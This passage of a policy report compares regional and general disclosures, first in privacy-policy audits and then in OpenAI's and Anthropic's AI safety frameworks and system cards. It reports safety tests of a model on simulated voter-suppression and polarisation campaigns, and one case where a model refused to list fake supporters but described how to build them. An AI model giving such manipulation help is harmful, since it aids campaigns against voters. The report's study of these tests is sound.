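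Northrop Grumman, the defence contractor, comes closest to the way AI developers divide their documents, because it covers one subject in separate notices for different audiences. In its notice for US job applicants, the company acknowledges using AI but says "such technologies are not used to make automated decisions". In its international notice, it says AI may help with decisions such as shortlisting candidates or ranking applications. Both statements could be true if a person always makes the final choice. But an American applicant would not learn that software might rank her application, and could easily conclude that it played no part in the decision. A tester who looks only for missing statements might pass the US notice because it mentions AI. The tester also has to ask whether the regional document would surprise someone who had read only the general one.

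### How far to trust the labels

Brackin calls the audit "hypothesis-generating" and acknowledges several weaknesses. The most serious is circularity. Brackin wrote and revised the labelling instructions, and settled about 280 disputes, using the same 123 policies that supplied the final count. Rules fitted to one set of documents may work less well on another. Brackin checked 91 of the disputes for bias. In 56, the decision went towards a label that could not support a siloed finding, and in 35 towards one that could. This is mildly reassuring, but the check covered only about a third of the disputes.

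All the instructions also came from one person's judgement. All three models agreed on 78.3% of segments, but they followed the same instructions, so they could agree and still be wrong. Their agreement shows that the instructions were clear enough to give repeatable results.

For an outside check, Brackin ran the method on OPP-115, a set of 115 policies that law students had labelled by hand. The result was a Cohen's kappa of 0.629. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

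kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people agree on 80% of segments and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. The law students' agreement with one another ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 depending on the category, so 0.629 is respectable. The method matched the students' label 81.3% of the time when all three agreed, and matched the majority label 57.7% of the time when they disagreed.

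OPP-115 dates from 2016, before the GDPR and the CCPA took effect. It has no labels for data sales, sensitive data as Brackin defines it, automated decisions or regional sections, so nobody has checked labels for these against human judgement. Brackin therefore gives the lower count of 138, which uses only the older categories of collection and third-party sharing.

However, even the lower count depends on unchecked steps. Each instance counts only if the models recognised a regional section, which is one of the new labels. That label was among those in dispute in nearly half of the 38 segments on which the models split three ways in Brackin's reliability analysis. Each instance also depends on a judgement that the general text contained no equivalent, which cannot be checked against OPP-115 because the law students never made that judgement. The figure of 138 is better supported than 282,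 but it lacks the human validation that "conservative" suggests.

Xie and colleagues showed that checking newer categories by hand is practical. They identified 34 kinds of content that ten privacy laws require, and found existing human labels for only about half. For most of the others, they labelled 50 positive and 50 negative examples themselves. They then scored their model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its findings that were right with the share of real cases it found. Its average score was 0.94, including 0.94 for automated decision-making, one of the categories still unchecked in Brackin's audit. These scores do not validate Brackin's labels, because the model, instructions and categories were different, but they suggest that a few days' labelling could have answered one of the main doubts about the audit.

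### Whether the practice really varies by region

A disclosure that appears only in a California section is a problem for Ohioans only if the company treats them the same way it treats Californians. Brackin assumes that it usually does, and sorts the 282 instances by how likely that assumption is to be true.

| Confidence that the practice is the same everywhere | Instances | What the tier contains |
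|---|---|---|
| Verified | 1 | Clearview AI |
| Strongly inferred | 77 | 49 disclosures about international data transfers; 28 from companies that run one global platform |
| Moderately inferred | 97 | 38 on biometric or other sensitive data; 34 on automated decisions; 25 on basic data collection |
| Weakly inferred | 107 | 52 on sales or sharing; 31 on how long companies keep data; 24 on regional processing |

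Data sales are the paper's main example, but most of them are in the weakest tier. A company can exclude some states from the data it sells, though Brackin thinks this is uncommon.

The 49 international transfers look misplaced in the strong tier. Brackin argues that a company that sends Europeans' data to other countries almost certainly moves Americans' data the same way. But the paper's example of legitimate regional disclosure, a company that keeps Europeans' data in Ireland and Germany, involves international transfers. Brackin also notes that the GDPR can lead companies to transfer European and American data differently. If the 49 transfers moved to the weak tier, the top three tiers would hold 126 instances, or 45% of the total, not the reported 62%.

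Brackin also relies on the fact that none of the policies said a siloed practice applied only to one region, although companies do use such language elsewhere, for instance when a service is available only in the United States. The argument has some force, but there is another explanation for the omission. Chen and colleagues note that businesses have little incentive to be specific, because a precise statement could limit what they do with data later. For example, a company that does not sell Texans' data today may avoid saying so in case it wants to start.

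Brackin suggests three questions for an outsider to ask. Could the company's systems plausibly treat regions differently? Does this kind of practice naturally vary by region, as the legal basis for processing does, or is it likely to be uniform, like the collection of faces for a single database? Does the company say it treats people elsewhere differently? A developer checking its own documents can instead ask its engineers whether the same model and safeguards run in every region.

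Outsiders can sometimes directly observe whether disclosures differ by region. *Cross-Jurisdictional Compliance with Privacy Laws*, by Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone, examined how 535 websites adapt their cookie consent notices to the laws of the EU, the UK, California and Canada. Regulators' case files can also help, because an investigator may have seen a company's internal systems.

Companies can also show different text to visitors in different regions. For *A Bilingual Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Policies*, Hosseini, Utz and colleagues collected policies in 2019 through internet connections in six places. Just under 6% of the policies mentioned the CCPA whether the connection was in California or Germany, so companies were mostly showing everyone the same text. But they also cite research showing that some websites hid their "Do Not Sell" links from visitors outside California.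 Brackin collected every policy through a US connection, which would not reveal such differences. A tester should load the documents from at least two regions, because a passage that is missing for some visitors is harder to find than one under an off-putting heading.

### Contradictions in the paper

The text and tables of Brackin's paper conflict in several places. The largest conflict concerns the 34 disclosures about automated decisions. One passage places all of them in GDPR sections, another places them mainly in California sections, and the results table lists all 34 under US sections and none under other countries. The text's figures for Roblox also conflict with the table. The text places all 41 of Roblox's instances in European sections, including nine on automated decisions and six on sensitive data, but the table's non-US column has none on automated decisions and only three on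 sensitive data.

A mislabelled table would explain most of this. In Brackin's list of categories, "regional" covers sections for Europe, California and Illinois, and "international" covers children's privacy and data transfers between countries. If the table's columns follow those labels, the note's description of the regional column as US-only is wrong. The total of 34 could still be right, but the paper doesn't show whether Californians or Europeans receive the information.

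The international column holds 58 of the 282 instances, and these don't fit the definition of siloed disclosure well. They come from sections such as "International transfers" and "Children's privacy," which aren't addressed to one jurisdiction. A parent in Ohio, for example, has good reason to read a section on children's privacy. Without these instances, the count falls to 224.

The paper also gives Roblox two levels of confidence, verified in its list of the 20 companies with the most instances and strongly inferred in the case study. The only verified instance in its table of tiers is Clearview's. The evidence for Roblox is an investor document showing that more than 70 million people use the platform each day on shared infrastructure. That makes uniform treatment likely, but a shared platform can still apply different rules to European accounts, so "inferred" is the better description.

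Two smaller discrepancies suggest that the numbers needed another check before release. The text reports nine instances for LinkedIn, which should put it near the top of the list of 20 companies, but LinkedIn isn't on the list. The paper also reports that the final instructions produced at least 93% agreement between models, but its rates for pairs of models are between 84% and 86%.

The basic pattern remains despite these errors, and anyone can confirm it by reading a policy such as Roblox's. The total of 282 is safe to cite if described as potential instances, but the breakdown between US and other sections is not safe to cite until Brackin corrects it.

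### How privacy laws changed what policies disclose

A disclosure is most likely to appear only in a regional section when laws require different things. Xie and colleagues identified 34 kinds of content across the GDPR and nine US state laws, but only six are required by all ten laws. These include the categories of data a company collects, its purposes and the kinds of third parties that receive the data. Only the GDPR requires a privacy policy to include how long the company keeps data, and only California requires one to include the purposes of selling or sharing it.

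Companies nevertheless disclose much that their home jurisdiction doesn't require. Xie and colleagues found that 82% of the largest US companies they examined gave a retention period, or the criteria for setting one, in their policies, compared with 90% of the largest EU companies. In both groups, 95% disclosed transfers of data to other countries, a disclosure that only the GDPR requires. Automated decision-making appeared in 43% of the US policies and 49% of the EU ones.

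These figures could mean that European law improved what Americans can read, or that the companies added the information to a European section. Xie and colleagues recorded whether a policy contained each kind of content, but not where it appeared, so their results fit both explanations. Someone could settle this by running Brackin's fourth step on their published dataset.

Material about people's rights spread less evenly. One of the 34 kinds of content, which only California requires, is an explanation of the right not to be discriminated against for using one's privacy rights. It appeared in the policies of 61% of the US companies and 11% of the EU ones. The text is mostly procedural, so Europeans lose little if they never see it.

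Readers of different languages may also see different disclosures. Hosseini and colleagues compared English and German privacy policies before and after the GDPR and the CCPA came into force. In English policies, the phrase "data portability", which refers to a GDPR right, became about twelve times as frequent after the GDPR. The phrase "opt out of sale" rose by only about a quarter after California began enforcing the CCPA, and most of the growth in text about Californians' rights came by early 2023, when an amendment strengthened the law. German policies showed no significant change after the CCPA, but the researchers could follow only 42 German-language websites throughout.

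Some companies outside the United States used the California wording in English. In early 2023, Hosseini and colleagues found 153 such companies, in 35 countries, that had a "Do Not Sell" link or a statement about selling data. None of the companies with German policies had such a link. Someone who reads only the German version of a site could therefore miss a disclosure that is addressed to everyone in the English version. A developer that translates its documents should run the equivalence test on each language version.

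Hosseini and colleagues also found 60 different wordings of the "Do Not Sell" link, although the statute prescribes one. A tester who searches the general text for the exact legal phrase would miss many equivalents and overcount the disclosures that appear only in a regional section. Keyword searches can find passages to read, but a person or a carefully checked model has to judge whether a passage means the same thing as the regional disclosure.

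### Replications and critiques

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or critique of Brackin's audit, although the materials for a replication are public. The project page of the Open Privacy Policy Taxonomy describes the labelled dataset, and Brackin explains in the paper where to find the segments and instructions. The project page still lists the paper under the title *Jurisdiction as Concealment*. The current title is milder and fits the evidence better, since Brackin does not allege that companies meant to deceive and thinks the pattern probably grew out of ordinary compliance work.

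Brackin names several results that would count against the findings, including a fresh sample in which fewer than 40% of major companies have siloed disclosures, a kappa below 0.4 between the audit's labels and those of human annotators, and evidence that most of the practices actually vary by region. The first threshold is generous, because a replication that found 45% would not count against the findings even though it would fall well below the audit's confidence interval.

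The most useful replication would test Brackin's judgements about which passages are equivalent, because every count depends on them and no outside annotator has checked them. Several lawyers could read the same pairs of regional and general passages without knowing how Brackin had classified them, and decide whether each general passage tells a reader the same thing as the regional one. They would probably disagree fairly often. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein observe that legal text often has several valid but conflicting interpretations, and that "it depends" may be the most common answer when someone asks what it means. If lawyers could not agree on cases like Clearview's, an AI developer would have good reason to avoid close calls and repeat the regional sentence word for word in the general document.

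## Comparing AI developers' regional and general documents

OpenAI and Anthropic suit the equivalence test because each publishes a compliance framework alongside an older voluntary policy. The two companies differ most on harmful manipulation, which the EU Code lists as a systemic risk and SB 53 leaves out. Anthropic reports its manipulation test and the result in its system card. OpenAI acknowledges in its compliance framework that it doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe this harm would be, and its voluntary policy seems to contain nothing equivalent.

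### What the companies publish

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety policy | Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) |
| Other general documents | System cards; Risk Reports every three to six months | System cards |
| Compliance framework | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
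| Stated legal purpose | SB 53, the EU Code and other rules that apply | SB 53, the EU Code and other frontier AI laws |
| Links between documents | The system card links to the compliance framework | An EU help page links to both frameworks and to the system cards |

The Anthropic entries come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The help page is *EU AI Act*, which OpenAI wrote for its customers.

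OpenAI also has a non-public document, its Safety and Security Framework, which is the text that the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of that document. Outsiders can't detect anything the summary omits by comparing public documents.

For other companies, the general documents are easier to identify than the regional ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). All three came out before SB 53 took effect, so a tester would have to look for later versions and for any separate California document. The list omits Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

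The Fable 5.1 system card has almost no regional labelling. Its headings name subjects, such as cyber risk or alignment, and none names a place or a law. The card mentions SB 53 and the Code under "Usage Policy and support", next to a note that Anthropic Ireland provides the models in the European Economic Area. Readers who skip that passage can still find a link to the compliance framework in the executive summary. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), follows section numbers that match the earlier card's, so Anthropic probably kept this arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

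### OpenAI on harmful manipulation

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be and describes three tiers of capability. A model reaches the top cyber tier, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

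OpenAI gives neither an estimate nor a tier for manipulation, though the passage refers to "this risk tier" without defining it. OpenAI says it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring a model after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists different risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists its tracked categories as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was also researching long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks. Neither group includes manipulation. The original framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion, so OpenAI seems to have dropped it in the April 2025 rewrite.

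On this evidence, the disclosure fails the equivalence test. A reader of only the Preparedness Framework could notice that manipulation is missing and conclude that OpenAI no longer considers it a severe risk. The Frontier Governance Framework states that OpenAI does consider it one and can't yet measure it. The two documents lead to opposite conclusions about how seriously OpenAI takes the risk, which is a bigger problem than a missing detail.

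A system card could still supply the equivalent. OpenAI says it publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards when it launches models, so a tester should search the card for its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before reaching a verdict. To be equivalent, the card would need to state explicitly that OpenAI has made no estimate. A card that doesn't mention manipulation wouldn't show whether OpenAI had tested for it and found nothing or had not tested at all.

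OpenAI's preference for monitoring is defensible because an influence campaign depends on accounts, platforms and an audience, none of which exist in a laboratory. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and it wouldn't cover a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

The position also looks limited compared with the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under the template, which is based mainly on the EU Code, a developer always assesses manipulation and defines at least one tier beyond its models' current abilities for every risk it selects. METR doesn't guarantee that the template matches the Code exactly, and OpenAI's unpublished framework may define tiers that the summary omits.

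OpenAI wrote one framework for both laws, which benefited Californians because a separate European framework might have gone only to the AI Office. OpenAI also combined the laws' definitions elsewhere in the document, where its description of loss of control joins the Code's language about shutting down a model to SB 53's list of crimes. OpenAI may commit itself to so little on manipulation partly because California could penalize it for breaking its own framework.

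### Anthropic on harmful manipulation

Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for manipulation, and Anthropic repeats them in the Fable 5.1 system card. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that normally takes several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

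Anthropic tested the model on simulated social media platforms. The model could open accounts, post messages and track the results over a campaign of several weeks, while the platforms banned some accounts and limited how often it could act. It had to depress turnout for a political candidate in one scenario, and find and inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide what it could do, and ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels.

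At the hardest level, the median scores were 29.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 28.5 for polarisation, compared with 24 and 23.5 for the previous model in the series, Mythos 5. The new scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model was close to the maximum score, so the test could no longer separate levels of ability near the threshold. And Claude models played the targets, so the test couldn't show whether real people would trust the model or keep their changed beliefs afterwards. The versions with full safety training refused the tasks.

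Anthropic's trouble in getting a clear answer gives some support to OpenAI's doubts about testing before release. But readers of the card learn that the question is open and that scores rose sharply within one series of models, so they can disagree with Anthropic's interpretation of those scores. The Preparedness Framework's list of categories contains no results or interpretation for readers to dispute.

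The card therefore passes the equivalence test. It describes the same risk as the compliance framework, gives the thresholds in numbers and adds a finding about a particular model. The finding is also in the executive summary, so people who never reach page 79 can see it. However, the passage doesn't describe the safeguards Anthropic must add if a model passes Tier 2. If the compliance framework does, that information would be siloed unless it also appears in another general document.

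The Responsible Scaling Policy alone would have failed the test. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not manipulation. Anthropic says in the policy that it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and will address additional legal requirements in "separate documents". This wording was already in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, so the division was deliberate. Manipulation appears in a general document only because Anthropic also included it in the system card.

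It isn't clear when the compliance framework began to cover manipulation. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of the framework listed cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. In July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, had nearly the same sentence but with "and harmful manipulation" added at the end. Anthropic most likely added the risk in between, perhaps to prepare for EU enforcement in August, but the December announcement might also have been incomplete.

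The Hub doesn't settle the matter. The longer list directly follows a sentence about publishing the framework in December 2025, so a reader could easily assume that it included manipulation from the start. If Anthropic added manipulation after January 1, 2026, and the change was material, SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days, which would give the date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that without change logs and reasons, outsiders struggle to tell a legitimate update to such a policy from a weakened commitment. Here the change strengthened the framework, but a tester still has difficulty reconstructing it.

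### Other differences between Anthropic's documents

Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no separate threshold for them. The system card fills this gap too, with about 14 pages on the model's hacking ability and the safeguards against misuse. The findings therefore appear in a general document, though the compliance framework may add detail about tiers.

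Nuclear and radiological weapons are a more doubtful case. In August 2025, Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, kept only the chemical and biological thresholds. The compliance framework covers all four kinds. The weapons section of the Fable 5.1 card covers chemical and biological risks, and no heading mentions nuclear or radiological ones. The Transparency Hub lists these risks, but the list is too vague to be equivalent to an account of how Anthropic assesses them.

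There may be a good reason for the change. OpenAI points out in its framework that nuclear weapons require fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A company could reasonably decide that its models add little to the danger. But if Anthropic made such a decision, a reader of its general documents should be able to find that out.

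The word "catastrophic" can also mislead someone who compares the documents. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and notes that it deals with SB 53's definition separately. Under SB 53, an incident that kills 60 people can be catastrophic. So when Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in the system card, a Californian who knows the statute could think the rating covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic may have had in mind. A tester who searches for matching words would wrongly count the two statements as equivalent.

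### OpenAI's commitments under EU law

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to reassess a model and update its Model Report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. This promise applies only to models that are subject to the EU AI Act. Further training, new uses or a serious incident could trigger a reassessment. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

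It lists three exceptions to the six-monthly update, which closely follow those in METR's template. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The capability exception is wider than METR's, which lets a developer skip the reassessment only if the model's tendencies, tools and access are also unchanged. A model that had become more deceptive but not more capable would fall under OpenAI's exception but not METR's, although OpenAI might still have to update the report under its more general promise.

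The restriction to the AI Act probably excludes few models, because OpenAI sells its main models in both Europe and the United States. Who receives the update matters more. OpenAI commits to updating the report but not to publishing the new version, and the Code allows it to send that version to the AI Office alone. If OpenAI found in month four that a model was better at helping novices with biological weapons than the launch tests had suggested, the AI Office would receive the revised case for accepting the risk. A hospital in Ohio that uses the model might still be relying on the system card from launch day. Outsiders cannot tell from the public text whether this has happened.

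In its December 2025 announcement, Anthropic recommended a federal law that would require developers to publish a system card when they release a model and update it whenever they substantially modify the model. Updates would then reach everyone who could read the original. The proposal would not cover cases where a developer learns something new about a model it hasn't modified.

OpenAI states on its help page about the AI Act that it publishes summaries of its training content to meet its obligations under Article 53. This information is substantive and applies everywhere, since the training data is the same for a user in Ohio as for one in Dublin. Anyone can open the page, but its title suggests that only European customers need to.

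To count as equivalent, a general document would have to be as detailed as the European summaries, and system cards can be very brief about training data. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes its training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It explains how its web crawler behaves but names no websites, whereas the EU template requires a list of the most heavily used domains. OpenAI's documentation under California's AB 2013 might contain some of the same facts as its European summaries, but it is also regional, so it wouldn't count as a general equivalent. A company could describe its training data in one document for Europeans and another for Californians and still leave it out of everything addressed to the general public.

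The help page also offers "relevant EU AI Act model documentation" to customers who fill in an EU reporting form. OpenAI lists this under EU customer support, so a company in Ohio that builds products on the same model can't tell whether it is eligible. It could ask, and OpenAI might well provide the documentation. Since the documentation isn't public, outsiders can't check whether it contains anything that the system cards lack.

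Some of the information on the page also applies outside Europe. OpenAI describes the digital watermarks and other markers that help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, and links to a general article on the subject. If that article covers the same methods, readers elsewhere can find the same information there.

### Results of the comparison

| Disclosure | Regional document | General documents | Result |
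|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has no estimate or tiers for manipulation | Frontier Governance Framework | Not among the Preparedness Framework's categories in late 2025 | Probably siloed, unless a system card states it |
| Anthropic's tiers for manipulation | Frontier Compliance Framework | System card gives the tiers and a test result | Equivalent elsewhere |
| Anthropic's findings on cyberattacks | Frontier Compliance Framework covers the risk | System card has a long section | Equivalent elsewhere |
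| How Anthropic assesses nuclear and radiological risks | Frontier Compliance Framework | No threshold in the voluntary policy and no heading in the system card | Probably siloed |
| Changes to OpenAI's risk assessments after release | Model Report updates, for models under the AI Act | No commitment to publish the updates | Undecidable from public text |
| OpenAI's training-data summaries | EU help page | An equivalent would need the same detail | Probably siloed, though open to anyone |
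| OpenAI's model documentation for customers | On request, through an EU form | Not public | Undecidable from public text |

The table covers only two companies and seven disclosures, chosen because they looked likely to differ, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for the industry. It shouldn't be compared with Brackin's 62.6% for privacy policies.

### Where general documents go further

No law requires some of the most informative AI documents. Anthropic commits in its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models wherever people use them. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on the risk that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic presents its argument as numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and then lists ways the argument could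 be wrong. A compliance framework would not normally contain this kind of argument about particular models.

The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. SB 53 requires summaries on this subject too, but they stay confidential. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. It can redact parts of a Risk Report, but must disclose each redaction in the public version. People outside California may therefore learn more about Anthropic's internal models from its general documents than Californians are entitled to learn under SB 53.

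These reports can change a reader's view of the risk. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The card refers readers to the August report for this explanation.

The card also covers elections in more detail than a list of risk tiers could. Anthropic gave the model 300 harmful election requests, and without added instructions it responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them. In longer conversations designed to wear down its refusals, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one of these conversations, it refused to make a list of fake supporters for a campaign but described how someone could construct one, an example that a voter would probably find more useful than the definition of Tier 2.

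OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the laws, so it can cover a dangerous model that took too little computation to count as a frontier model. OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, would not apply to such a model.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's general Frontier Safety Framework already listed harmful manipulation as a form of misuse in 2025, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and organised its risks around capability thresholds. Google may have done this with the EU Code in mind, but anyone reading its main policy can find the risk there. OpenAI could also include manipulation in its Preparedness Framework.

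### Whether the risk is the same everywhere

Many of the risks described in AI documents cross borders. A person in one country can use a model to run an influence campaign in another, even if the voters it targets have never used the model and can't buy it. Selling a model only in certain places therefore doesn't justify leaving a finding on manipulation or biological weapons out of the developer's general documents.

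The model itself is usually the same too. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude was available in more than 160 countries. It does offer its strongest model with different safeguards, but these vary by whether users have been vetted rather than by region. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Findings about what the model can do therefore apply to both, but findings about what it will do for an unvetted user may apply only to Fable.

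Governments can interrupt access at short notice. The software vendor Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, records that access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, after the US government issued an export-control directive. The trade publication SecurityBrief UK later reported that Fable 5 was available to all users worldwide. The system card stayed online during the suspension, so people could read about the model's risks while they couldn't use it. A similar order could leave a model available in one country but not another for months. The developer should then state in the general document which countries have access.

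Some safeguards work less well in one place than another even when the company uses the same text everywhere. In its consumer app, Anthropic instructs Claude to refer people with signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation. The referral is probably less useful in Dublin than in Ohio. Language could matter more than location. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but it doesn't break down the results of the influence-campaign test by language. Claude might write much less persuasive propaganda in Hausa than in English, or its refusals might be easier to get around in Hausa.

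Differences like these are a reason to include more detail in the general document. A system card could give results for several languages side by side, so everyone could see which ones applied to them. If a developer put the Hausa results only in a document for Nigeria, researchers elsewhere would miss a weakness that anyone writing to the model in Hausa could exploit.

### Existing audits of AI documentation

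No published study appears to have compared AI developers' regional and general documents systematically. Existing evaluations mostly measure how much companies disclose or how good their policies are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for instance, scored most companies near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all of them below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. These scores don't show whether a company whose voluntary policy scored badly has made better commitments in a document for regulators.

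A transparency index can hide the problem if it gives credit for a disclosure wherever it appears. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), uses a system card and a help-centre article together as evidence on web crawling. This is a fair way to find out whether a company has disclosed something, but a company could earn the same credit by putting the information on a page that only Europeans are likely to read.

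The closest existing work is the Future of Life Institute's comparison of how companies govern risk, which lists the EU Code's requirements beside the general policies of eight developers. An auditor could add each company's compliance framework as another column and apply Brackin's criteria row by row. With so few companies, two lawyers could do this by hand, without the automatic labelling that caused much of the doubt about Brackin's counts.

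Auditors would need to record the version and date of every document. Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could help teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, it covered models that could replace scarce experts, and damage comparable to that of COVID-19 was enough. A tier in the compliance framework might match one version of the policy and not the other, so an auditor who downloaded the documents a few months apart could mistake a change over time for a regional difference.

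## Judging whether readers outside the region will find it

OpenAI's admission that it can't yet estimate the risk of harmful manipulation is in a public document, but a reader in Ohio may not open it or think it concerns her. As of January 2026, Brackin knew of no study measuring how often people skip a section because its heading names a place where they don't live. The evidence on reading habits is therefore indirect and comes from privacy policies, terms of service and web searches, not AI documentation.

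### How readers choose what to read

*Information foraging theory* compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. Pirolli and Card's *Information foraging* (1999) divides the problem into three kinds of model. Patch models cover how long people stay in a cluster of information, such as a web page or a section of a document. Diet models cover which items are worth pursuing at all. Scent models cover how people guess the value of something from cues they can see before reading it, such as headings. These cues are called *information scent*. If the scent is weak, people may give up on the source, according to *Information Farming* (2026).

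The rule for whether to start on a section comes from biologists' model of a predator choosing prey. The predator tries to get the highest long-term average rate of energy, as *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* explains, and it can't search for prey while it is handling some. It should therefore stop for an animal only if the energy per minute of handling beats the average it would get by moving on. For a reader, the rule becomes:

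p × v / t > R

Here p is the chance, judging by the heading, that the section contains something useful to her. The value of that information is v, the reading time in minutes is t, and R is the value per minute she expects from doing something else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning about data sales is worth 20 points to a reader in Ohio. A section headed "Your California Privacy Rights" takes four minutes to read, and the rest of the policy gives her about 1 point per minute. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the California section is relevant to her, so its expected value is 0.05 × 20 / 4 = 0.25 points per minute, and she skips it. If the same section were headed "Who we sell your data to", she might put the chance at 60%, which would make it worth 3 points per minute, and she would read it. At 20%, the section would be worth as much per minute as the rest of the policy,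 because 0.2 × 20 / 4 = 1.

If the section contains the information, reading it is worth 5 points per minute, five times what she gets elsewhere. She applied the rule correctly and still lost out, because the heading led her to underestimate the section. The basic biological model rules out this kind of mistake. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists the patch model's assumptions, including that the forager is "completely informed" and recognises each type of patch on meeting it.

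A reader who opens the section may still leave too early. In the patch model, a forager's rate of gain eventually falls the longer it stays in a patch, and it should leave when that rate drops to the average elsewhere. If the California section begins with a minute of instructions for submitting a request, the reader may close it before reaching the tables of what the company sells.

R also depends on what else the reader could be doing. Someone signing up for a social network might value getting in at 10 points per minute, so she would skip the section under either heading. A researcher who has set aside the afternoon to read the policy might have an R of 0.1 and would read the section under either heading. In this example, the heading changes the outcome only for readers with an R between 0.25 and 3.

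The theory predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) cites evidence that searchers move to other sources as scent declines, and that they look further down a page of search results if it seems to contain many relevant ones. We can't infer from either finding what an Ohio reader thinks when she sees the word "California". If most people put the chance at 30% instead of 5%, the example's conclusion would reverse and regional headings would do little harm.

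### What people do with privacy policies

Most people never get as far as a heading. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and 74% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. The policy should have taken about 30 minutes to read, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds. A few slow readers raised that average, and the median was 14 seconds, long enough to read about 60 words.

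All participants then had to go through the terms of service, where the researchers had planted clauses about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and about handing over a first-born child as payment. Of these participants, 98% missed the clauses, which had no regional heading. A disclosure can therefore fail to reach people even when it is in text meant for everyone.

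In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. 77.6% skipped the policy, and those who opened it spent about 70 seconds reading. In a survey the researchers cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. If a developer asked its customers whether they read system cards, they would probably overstate their reading too.

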